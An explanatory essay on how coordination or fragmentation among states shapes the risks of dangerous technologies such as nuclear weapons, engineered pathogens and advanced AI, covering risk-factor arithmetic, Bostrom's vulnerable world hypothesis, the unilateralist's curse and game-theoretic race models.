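# How coordination or fragmentation among states changes the course of dangerous technologies

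## What it means to measure the effect of coordination

Some technologies could kill a large part of humanity or permanently damage its prospects. Nuclear weapons are the oldest of these dangerous technologies. Engineered pathogens, large-scale interference with the climate and advanced artificial intelligence are later candidates. Coordination is the degree to which states can make and keep joint decisions about a technology. Fragmentation is the opposite condition, in which many states decide separately, distrust one another and cannot hold one another to commitments. Political scientists, economists and researchers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or another loss from which humanity never recovers) have all asked how much the degree of coordination affects the course of a dangerous technology.

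We can imagine the same invention in two different worlds. A government laboratory discovers how to make a weapon about as destructive as a hydrogen bomb from materials any mid-sized chemical industry can supply. In a world of two hostile blocs, the government classifies the discovery and starts building, because it assumes the other side is only a year or two behind. Spies carry a garbled version to the other bloc, which starts its own programme and skips the slower safety tests. Some years later, both blocs have arsenals they can launch within minutes, and several of their allies want their own.

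In the other world, inspectors from an international agency have the right to enter every chemical plant of the relevant size. The government reports its discovery because the inspectors would probably find the work anyway and the penalties for hiding it are heavy. The agency puts the key ingredients under seal. Somebody may still attempt a breakout, a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to hold back. Inspectors from forty countries also now know roughly how the weapon works, a danger that the more secretive world did not have. Still, the two worlds are probably not equally likely to destroy themselves. Measuring the effect of coordination means estimating how much that likelihood differs and which of the differences between the worlds causes the gap.

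### What varies when coordination varies

At least five things separate the world with inspectors from the world of blocs, and they need not move together.

The number of independent deciders is the number of actors who can develop or use the technology without anyone else's permission. Enmity, in models of technology races, is how much worse a competitor finds a rival's safe victory than its own. A government with zero enmity does not mind who develops the technology first as long as the winner is careful, while one with high enmity would rather run a serious risk of disaster than come second. When Britain tested a nuclear weapon in 1952 and France did in 1960, the number of deciders rose, but enmity changed much less because both countries were American allies.

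Transparency is how much each side can see of what the others are doing. It includes verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, but it also includes spying. American and Soviet satellites gave each government a fair idea of the other's missile silos even when the two agreed on little else. Trust is the expectation that others will keep their word where nobody can check. Enforcement power is the ability to stop or punish a party that breaks its word. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples, but nobody managed to stop its weapons program, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

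Two people who both want "more coordination" may be asking for different things. Someone who accepts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that some possible inventions would by default devastate any civilisation that reached them, will care mostly about enforcement and may want a world police force. Transparency will matter more to someone who thinks wars start through misunderstanding, and that person may want only a hotline.

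Coordination can also be general, in the sense of good relations overall, or specific to one technology. The Cold War superpowers had very little general coordination. Yet in August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, while the United States was fighting in Vietnam against an army that the Soviet Union helped to supply. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, seven weeks before Soviet tanks entered Prague. In 1977 the Soviet government told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari, and pressure from both superpowers helped to prevent it. Neither wanted more nuclear states, and this shared interest was enough for them to cooperate despite their poor relations. States with good relations can also fail to cooperate on a specific technology. In 1946 the US Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation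 with Britain, a close ally that had helped to build the first bomb.

A measure of general relations, such as trade or voting in the United Nations, would therefore get both of these cases wrong. But the two kinds are not independent. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk on how the largest risks had changed, Toby Ord pointed out that the United States and Russia would have to negotiate any replacement for New START, the last treaty limiting their nuclear forces, while on opposite sides of a proxy war in Ukraine.

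### What coordination is supposed to change

A technology's trajectory includes when it arrives, how far anyone develops it, who holds it, how safe it is and whether anyone uses it. Coordination may improve one of these and worsen another. States that pool their scientists might get a technology sooner and make it safer. States that fear one another may spend heavily on weapons, but also on defences, which would help against accidents and terrorists too. And if all states adopt the same policy, they can all make the same mistake at once, whereas states that act separately try several policies.

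Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that merely believing great powers are in an AI arms race could do harm, whether or not the rival is actually a threat. This belief could discourage cooperation on other matters, weaken safety precautions and push investment towards autonomous weapons. These effects change different parts of a technology's trajectory, so a researcher who reports a single number has to choose among them. Researchers who study existential risk usually report the probability of existential catastrophe. This lets them compare different technologies, but it leaves out a great deal, including every disaster from which humanity would recover.

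### The difference between two worlds

The effect of coordination on a chosen outcome is the probability the outcome would have at one level of coordination minus the probability it would have at another, with everything that does not depend on coordination held fixed. Ord gave this idea a standard form in his book *The Precipice* (2020), where he discusses it in terms of risk factors. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen restate these as conditions that may not be existential risks themselves but raise the probability of an existential catastrophe or reduce the ability to respond to one. The usual example is a great-power war, which might leave most of humanity alive and still drive the countries in it to build or use something worse.

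Let X be an existential catastrophe and let f be the level of some risk factor F. Write f_sq for its present, status quo level and f_min for the lowest level it could take. The contribution of F to existential risk is then

Pr(X | f = f_sq) − Pr(X | f = f_min)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe this century is 10% and would be 7% with no fragmentation at all. Fragmentation then contributes three percentage points. We can compare this with the risk from asteroids or pandemics, as Ord did when he guessed that great-power war accounts for about a tenth of the total risk. But we cannot add it to those risks, because the three points consist of nuclear wars, pandemics and other catastrophes that fragmentation made more likely, and adding them would count those catastrophes twice.

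Subtraction is only one way to express such an effect. Our World in Data's *Risk ratios, odds ratios, risk differences* (2023) sets out the alternatives that health researchers use. If coordination cuts a risk from 6% to 4%, the difference is two percentage points and the ratio is 1.5. If it cuts a risk from 0.06% to 0.04%, the ratio is still 1.5, but the difference is only 0.02 percentage points. Someone who hears that racing "raises the risk by half" therefore also needs to know the risk under coordination.

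The probabilities in the formula also have to be causal, counting only the safety that coordination itself produces. Ord separates two reasons that an estimate of climate risk fell. Humanity's efforts brought emissions below the worst projections, which lowered the danger. Separately, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme warming look less probable without changing the climate. News about coordination can lower a risk estimate for both kinds of reason. If rival states sign a ban on a weapon, the ban may have made the world safer, or signing it may only show that their generals had found the weapon useless.

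f_min presents a further difficulty. At zero fragmentation, a single agency would make all top-level decisions. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called this condition a singleton. The agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The idea is broader than world government. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful and friendly machine, or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced would each qualify. All of them could solve global coordination problems, including dangerous arms races. Bostrom thought humanity would more likely than not end up with a singleton eventually.

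A singleton is the most coordinated arrangement possible, but not obviously the safest. When one state among many adopts ruinous policies, others overtake or invade it, its people leave, and its reformers can copy examples from abroad. Bostrom observes that none of these correctives would work against a bad singleton, which might also be permanently stable. Existential risk in Ord's sense includes an inescapable dystopia, so the probability of catastrophe could fall as fragmentation declines, then rise again as fragmentation approaches zero. In that case, Ord's subtraction would understate what moderate coordination could achieve, and the result might be negative. For most practical purposes, it is better to compare the present world with one that is somewhat more coordinated in a specified way.

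### Danger over time

A probability of catastrophe means little without a stated period, so modellers often use a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is a constant h per year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for t years is (1 − h)^t. At 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century and a 37% chance of surviving a millennium. *What is existential security?* points out that even a very low constant risk makes catastrophe practically certain in the end. Lasting safety requires a hazard rate that keeps falling or is extremely low.

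If coordination permanently halved the 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe, the time until the chance of survival falls to 50% would increase from about 690 years to about 1,390. If coordination instead made the annual risk halve every fifty years, the chance of catastrophe over the whole future would be only about 7%.

Estimates of the annual extinction risk vary widely. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses 0.00016% from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, and 0.00385% from experts in the relevant fields. The same proportional reduction in risk would be worth 24 times as much on the experts' figure. The paper's model also covers actions that raise risk in one way and lower it in another. Speeding up science by a year adds a year in a dangerous period, so a programme that does this has to cut the annual risk by about 2% of its value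 before it lowers extinction risk on balance.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Bostrom's distinction between state risk, which accumulates for as long as the world remains in some condition, and step risk, which occurs once, during a particular transition. Missiles on alert pose a state risk. If the chance of accidental war is 1% each year, the total is about 10% after ten years and 18% after twenty. The first atomic test, in 1945, posed a step risk. Physicists on the project had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Delaying the test by a year would not have added to whatever danger there was, and would have given them time to check the calculation.

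McAleese's example is the creation of superintelligent AI. He guessed that each year of delay would let safety research lower the risk of creating it by about one percentage point. Natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes total only about 0.0001% a year, so delay would clearly be worthwhile if they were the only danger of waiting. It would stop being worthwhile if the other dangers of waiting exceeded about 1% a year. McAleese stresses that these figures are rough guesses, but the same comparison applies to any technology that people can develop quickly or slowly.

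Coordination can affect both the risk of war before a dangerous technology arrives and the risk of disaster when it does. Suppose that hostile blocs will reach such a technology in five years, with a 1% chance of ruinous war each year until then and a 20% chance of disaster on arrival. The total risk is about 24%. Now suppose that they agree to take twenty years, which halves the chance of disaster on arrival, but remain just as hostile. The total rises to about 26%, because they face the risk of war for fifteen more years. If the agreement also improves relations, and the yearly chance of war drops to 0.3%, the total is about 15%. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why it matters how states would treat one another during any proposed pause.

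### Why the difference is hard to observe

The effect of coordination is hard to isolate because there is only one world history, whereas a health researcher can compare thousands of smokers with thousands of non-smokers. The number of nuclear warheads has fallen since 1986, and arms-control treaties are one possible cause. But the same period also brought a reforming Soviet leader, an economic crisis and then the end of the Soviet Union, and nobody can rerun it without the treaties. Researchers can compare regions, periods and technologies instead, though there are few cases and they influence one another.

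Coordination also responds to danger. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew directly out of world wars, so a simple tally would associate ambitious peace institutions with mass death and make coordination look useless or harmful. The bias can also make coordination look more effective than it is, since governments find it easiest to give up weapons they never much wanted. A statistician might correct for the response to danger if it were regular, but Covid suggests that it is not. In Ord's account, people united against the pandemic for a few months before they split along the usual national and political lines, and spending on defence against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States.

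Finally, the worst outcomes have never happened, and if they had, there might be nobody left to record them. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* says that estimating these likelihoods is speculative and depends on new and creative methods. *A Critique of The Precipice* objects that forecasters of these events get almost no feedback, and that there is no evidence that forecasting is useful more than about five years ahead. Its four writers could not agree on whether giving a numerical estimate was better than giving none.

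Researchers use proxies they can count, such as accidents, near misses and the size of arsenals. These are worth counting, but how they relate to the risk of catastrophe is uncertain. Ord knew of no established scientific pathway by which an all-out war with the arsenals of the time would lead to human extinction. Even someone who knew exactly how many warheads a treaty had removed would have to guess how much it had reduced the risk of extinction.

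## Why the effect depends on the kind of technology

How much coordination among states matters depends on who can use a technology, what they gain by using it and whether a single failure is enough to cause disaster. If every government agreed to give up hydrogen bombs, the agreement might hold, because only governments have ever built them. A similar agreement would do much less about a bomb that a student could assemble at home.

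### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known attempt to sort technologies in this way. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If someone does, we cannot put it back, because we cannot un-invent a technology.

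Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation means either the death of at least 15% of the world's people or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than 7.5% of the world's people, half the threshold for deaths.

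Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

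He treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The good record of past inventions doesn't disprove it, since one black ball among millions of white ones would make it true.

### Which dangers an agreement would remove

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. In that case, Szilard could not have explained the danger to other physicists without spreading the secret. The United States might have closed its physics departments, but the dismissed students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Eventually almost anyone could have destroyed a city, and hundreds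 of people probably would have done so.

This "easy nukes" scenario is a type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Greater destructiveness can make up for less ease of use, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years.

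An agreement among states cannot remove this danger by itself, because the people who would use the technology never signed it and no punishment deters them. Bostrom finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, or over 8,000 in a world of eight billion. He suggests that converting half of them might cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because we have so little idea how many such people a future technology would require. The number could be one, a hundred or a hundred thousand. Halving the group shrinks it by only 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the number required is equally likely to lie anywhere across a range of three to six orders of magnitude, halving the group has only a 5 to 10% chance of bringing it below that number.

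The remaining option is policing. In Bostrom's most extreme version, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software monitors the recordings, and officers intervene when someone seems to be preparing an attack. This would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. States would still have to coordinate, since a pandemic could start in any country that refused to monitor its citizens. Some technologies allow milder options. Cheap vaccines and good masks would reduce the harm from many pathogens, and a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine, but neither measure would help against a bomb made of glass and batteries.

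Bostrom's example of a type-2a vulnerability is "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s each superpower expected enough of its missiles to survive a surprise attack for it to retaliate, partly because some were on submarines that the other side could not reliably find. Suppose instead that submarines had been easy to track, that one explosion could wreck other warheads over a wide area, and that nobody could detect a launch in time to respond. Whoever struck first would have suffered fairly little damage. Knowing this, each side would have had a reason to strike first, even if neither was led by fanatics.

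Here states lack an agreement with one another, and watching citizens more closely would do little. It might even make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing and conscripting their people. Bostrom writes that effective global governance makes the solution trivial, because the governing body can forbid destructive use and send inspectors. This is close to true by definition, since he defines strong global governance as the capacity to solve such problems reliably. But during the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war threatened them, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Lower enmity might do as much as any institution. Bostrom observes that the scenario would be far less alarming if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

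Inspectors also need to be able to recognise the technology they are looking for. *The Manhattan Trap*, which opposes a race to build artificial superintelligence, holds that verification has worked where a technology is easy to tell apart from civilian ones and is not integrated into the economy. It claims that a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, which seems doubtful while companies train commercial models on the same kinds of chips with much the same methods. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers traditional arms control poorly suited to such AI. It also asks whether the AI would mainly upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. States could in principle settle a changed nuclear balance among themselves, but the spread of destructive power to many people would be closer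 to a world where nuclear weapons were easy to make.

A type-2b vulnerability involves many people who each do a little damage. In Bostrom's hypothetical "worse global warming", carbon dioxide heats the planet several times more strongly than it really does, and the world faces 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C. No single person or state could devastate civilisation this way, but almost everybody gains by adding to the problem. Bostrom suspects that a saving of less than 1% of income would tempt half the world's population into an action of this kind. An agreement to cut emissions would remove most of the danger. Ordinary law enforcement could carry it out, because emissions take time to build up, governments can punish polluters afterwards, and a few who escape would make little difference. Reaching the agreement is harder, because each state would prefer the others to bear the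 cost.

Coordination would not help with "surprising strangelets", a scenario in which a physics experiment unexpectedly turns the whole planet into an exotic substance called strange matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in it would not contribute. Bostrom reserves his type 0 for accidents caused by bad luck, where even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead because they believed the benefits outweighed the risks.

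Few real accidents would come down to luck alone. Suppose that calculations before the first atomic test had left a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. American leaders would have wanted to wait but feared that Hitler would not. If they had gone ahead and ignited the atmosphere, the cause would have been partly a miscalculation and partly the war. Coordination should therefore prevent some accidents that look like pure bad luck.

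### When one actor is enough

A dangerous release can happen without bad motives or rivalry. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty countries that can each cool the Earth by putting sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Each sincerely asks whether this would be good for the world. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead, and the average temperature drops by almost a degree. The unilateralist's curse is that when any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everybody.

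Suppose that a release would in fact be harmful, and that each of n actors has a chance p of wrongly judging it safe. Each judges correctly with probability 1 − p. If their errors are independent, all n judge correctly with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that somebody releases is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each actor independently has a 1% chance of releasing a dangerous technology, the chance that at least one does is 9.6% with 10 actors and 39.5% with 50. This problem, called the unilateralist's curse, gets much worse when actors make larger errors in judging the value of a release. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each actor's estimate is the true value of the release plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, each actor has about a 16% chance of thinking the release worthwhile. With four such actors, the chance of a release is about 50%.

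The idea comes from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) starts from the same comparison, in which all the other bidders would think the winner had paid too much.

The formula assumes that governments make their judgments independently. If fifty governments all followed the advice of one scientific panel, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a release would fall to 1%. Real governments share some of their evidence and advisers, so the true chance for fifty of them is probably between 1% and 39.5%.

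Giving every state a veto creates the opposite problem. Suppose ten states must all approve a beneficial technology, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all ten approve is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Bostrom and colleagues cite treaties that take effect only when every signatory has ratified them, and vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. A rule that requires everyone's consent can block a useful vaccine or a safety agreement as well as a weapon.

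A majority vote does better in both cases. If release requires six votes out of ten, the harmful technology is approved less than once in a billion times, and the beneficial one 99.8% of the time. These figures would not hold if voters made the same errors. Majority voting also comes close to the best possible result in the model that Bostrom and colleagues use. But the losing side has to obey the vote, which is hard to guarantee among states. Where a vote isn't possible, each actor can demand stronger evidence before acting alone. With four actors, the best rule in the model is to go ahead only if the release looks at least one standard deviation better than doing nothing.

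Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves without government help. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the following February.

One objection is that much progress has come from people who ignored the opinions of those around them. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most people with access would presumably have refused. They concede that their principle might not have improved history on balance, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* presses this point against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies discouraged independence so strongly that some extra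 boldness did good. One failure began in 1859, when a landowner named Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Australians survived the rabbits and could learn from them, so a tally of such cases is a poor guide to releases that might leave nobody able to learn.

### Weakest links and best shots

Whether one bad decision ruins everything depends on how individual efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a low-lying island where each resident maintains a stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so everyone's safety depends on the "weakest link". In a "best shot" case, only the most successful effort counts, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile. In other cases, the contributions add up.

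Scott Barrett, another economist, later applied this distinction to problems that states share. Smallpox could not be eradicated until it stopped spreading in the last country that had it, Somalia, where the last case occurred in 1977. One good attempt by anyone would be enough to deflect an asteroid. Climate change depends on everyone's combined emissions.

Suppose all 193 members of the United Nations must prevent their citizens from making a deadly pathogen, and each independently has a 99% chance of succeeding. The chance that all succeed is only 14%. A pathogen agreement that left out a few unwilling states might achieve little, whereas a climate agreement that left out countries with 2% of emissions could still deal with the other 98%.

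Fragmentation may even help with best shots. If ten states each run their own vaccine programme, and each has an independent 20% chance of success, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. A joint programme with ten times the money might not match that if it followed only one approach. But if each state hopes that another will pay, there may be no programme at all.

The same technology can pose several of these problems. Inventing a vaccine is a best-shot problem, but using it to eradicate a disease requires every country's help. States might do well to compete to invent the vaccine and then cooperate to eradicate the disease.

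### How coordination could make things worse

The harm from a shared mistake depends on how far the damage spreads. Suppose anyone who writes a safety rule has a 10% chance of getting it badly wrong. If ten states write their own rules independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, while a single authority writing one rule for all of them has a 10% chance of failing everywhere. If the damage from a bad rule stays within the state that wrote it, separate rules are much safer, because the states that chose well can help the others and serve as examples.

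The comparison reverses if one state's mistake harms the whole world. The chance that at least one of the ten states gets its rule wrong is 65%, compared with 10% for the single authority. Preserving diversity is a good reason to let countries regulate their own factories differently, but not to let each decide how carefully its laboratories should handle a virus that could kill billions.

Lasting tyranny is a more serious danger. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that turning to world government to prevent catastrophes could lead to something worse than the catastrophes. In a chapter he quoted on Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He argued on Econlib (2005) that a totalitarian state lasts only if it can find successors who believe in it. While freer rivals exist, it must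 expose its future leaders to the outside world or fall dangerously behind, and what they see there demoralises them. A world government would have no outside rivals, so it could safely stagnate.

Caplan admits that his 5% figure involves guesswork. Spread evenly over a thousand years, it is about 0.005% a year, slightly more than the 0.00385% that experts gave for the annual risk of extinction. But 5% is his overall probability of such a tyranny, and the effect of coordination is the difference between the probability with it and the probability without it. A treaty against nuclear tests would presumably add almost nothing to the probability, while a world police force that made everyone wear a camera around their neck could add a great deal.

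Bayesian Investor's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a review of the book that contains Caplan's chapter, highlights the claim that totalitarian regimes are worse at foreseeing disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously. Such a regime might contain a familiar pathogen well but completely overlook a new danger.

Bostrom accepts that his surveillance system might become a tool of oppression, even if its builders meant to leave it switched off until an emergency. He replies that a system designed carefully in a calm period could keep frightened governments from building a worse one after a disaster. He also suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies before anyone could use it. It is uncertain whether such safeguards would stop a determined ruler.

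Even without a tyrant, a government that can solve a problem may not want to. Many states could end their fossil fuel subsidies on their own, but they keep paying because the recipients care more about the money than the taxpayers do. A world government would face similar pressures, and it could spread the cost over even more taxpayers.

It would also have its own reasons to acquire dangerous technologies. Bostrom suggests that it might keep nuclear weapons as insurance against a breakout, and his surveillance scheme relies on AI that watches everyone. Rulers could use both against their opponents. They might also suppress inventions that protect people from disasters but make them harder to control. Governments have killed large numbers of their own citizens before. About a fifth of Cambodians died under the Khmer Rouge, a larger share than the 15% of humanity used to define devastation.

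These arguments are strong against a world state with unlimited powers but much weaker against an inspectorate for particular laboratories or a ban on one weapon. Bostrom himself recommends starting with limited steps, such as background checks on laboratory staff and better tracking of key materials, but warns that these would cover only some of the dangers.

### Competition and who chooses the future

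Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, expects hostility between states to make them skimp on safety and become more inclined to use AI as a weapon. Bostrom had argued that rival teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. But Tomasik adds that they would not share what they learned about making it more capable either, so secrecy slows both kinds of work. He is unsure which effect is larger.

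Competition is often useful. When companies undercut one another, they lose profits but their customers gain. Tomasik thinks a race can be good when it speeds up something beneficial and not risky, but general AI does not meet that condition. He thinks the best hope may be a world government with a monopoly on military development, because it would have no rivals to race against.

He also thought that a race between governments could easily be better than one among a dozen private developers, who might find compromise impossible. He expected governments to take control eventually, but private companies have led the field so far. Better relations between states would therefore help only if governments could also restrain their own companies.

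Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* applies the worry about competition to all of history. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the hunter-gatherers around them. But farming fed more people on the same land, and larger populations tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years farming spread almost everywhere, although most people would probably not have chosen it. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition leads the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen.

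Three conditions could keep competition from pushing groups into practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. A world government could ban such practices. Strong coordination among many parties could do the same without a central authority. In the 1970s, for example, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, moved along one spot each day, and enforced the system themselves. A strong defensive advantage could also let a group ignore its competitors. Some Andaman Islanders kept hunting and gathering because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

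Assadi turns this into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these)

If each condition has a 50% chance of being absent given that the earlier ones are absent, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5%. For that chance to be below 1%, each condition would need to be about 80% likely to be present even if the earlier ones were absent. These probabilities assume that humanity does not go extinct first.

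The bound also assumes that competition always wins when all three conditions are absent. Assadi finds it hard to see how competition could lose in that case, but this is not a proof. Many countries today restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, apparently at some economic cost, and no one has conquered them as a result. Assadi suspects that inefficiency is unusually easy to survive at present, because technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate inefficient habits and most people live far above subsistence.

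How much coordination matters for a technology also depends on whether it favours defence or attack. States can protect themselves without agreements if a new invention makes defence cheap and reliable, but if it favours attack, they need either agreements or a single power that can impose peace. Assadi suggests that coordination among many states may be more promising, and does not recommend building a single power because it might become the permanent tyranny that Caplan describes.

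## Game theory of races between rivals

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its main tool is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. If two neighbouring countries each keep a large army because the other does, they may be in an equilibrium even though both would rather spend the money on something else. Race models apply this idea to rivals developing a dangerous technology. They represent coordination through quantities that the modeller can vary, such as the number of rivals, how much each hates to lose and how much each knows about the others.

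### When safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the model that much of the later work starts from. They designed it for AI but thought it would fit other technologies that give the first developer a large advantage.

In one model of a race, several teams compete to build a technology. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone. For example, a careful team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.9 scores 0.3, so it loses to a less capable team with capability 1.0 and safety 0.6, which scores 0.4. The winning team then has a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

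Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. With e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's other two parameters are n, the number of teams, and µ, which measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, while cutting safety can add at most 1 to its score. When µ is large, skill therefore decides most races and cutting safety gains little.

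Take two bitter rivals, with n = 2, e = 1 and µ = 1.5, and suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. This is less strange than it sounds, because a laboratory may know its own budget but not how hard the problem is. If a team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.67 percentage points. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, where s is the safety level. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which costs it 0.5 percentage points. The gain and the cost balance at s = 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%. In general the risk is

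1 − µ/(en)

or zero if µ is at least en.

If everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's safety, s. It would then succeed with a probability of at most s − Δ, whereas letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to it. It therefore accepts defeat as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. A leader who is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) must keep its safety at or below 0.3 to be sure of winning, which means at least a 70% risk of disaster. Averaged over all the gaps that could arise, the risk is 52%.

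In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams can then be careful, and weak ones take most of the risks. The table shows the risk of disaster in all three cases and how it changes when one number changes and the others stay the same.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
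| Five teams | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| µ of 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

More teams and more enmity make this race more dangerous, and a greater role for skill makes it safer. The one exception is that extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut corners. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, for example, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

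Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, and that the most dangerous thing teams can learn is that the race is close. Their suggestions for lowering the risk include merging teams, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. They admit that keeping capabilities secret could make it harder to build the trust such agreements need.

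### Luck, losers and the number of racers

In that model the slightest lead guarantees victory, and only the winner can cause a disaster. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) relaxes both assumptions in a race between two firms or states. It adds a parameter called decisiveness, which measures how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. The earlier model is the case in which decisiveness is infinite.

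Real races involve a good deal of luck. A state with fewer scientists may still happen to try the right method first. For most of the parameter values that Emery and colleagues examined, races with more luck are no more dangerous than races with less, and often safer, because cutting corners gives a state less of an advantage.

Luck also changes the effect of knowing a rival's capability. Rivals compete less if they discover that their capabilities are far apart, and more if they discover that they are close. When luck matters very little, the increase in competition between close rivals is the larger effect, so public knowledge of capabilities does more harm than private knowledge. As luck becomes more important, the decrease between distant rivals becomes the larger effect, and public knowledge is often safer. During the wartime atomic bomb project, the American government put speed ahead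 of safety partly because it did not know how much progress Germany had made.

The draft also covers races in which losers can cause disasters. A laboratory that comes second in a race to make a biological weapon, for example, can still leak the pathogen. The more the losers' precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because losers tend to be weaker competitors who have taken fewer precautions. Each side also has less reason to take precautions when everyone's safety depends partly on what the others do. High enmity is more harmful in these races and in very decisive ones.

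*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of competitors affects the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

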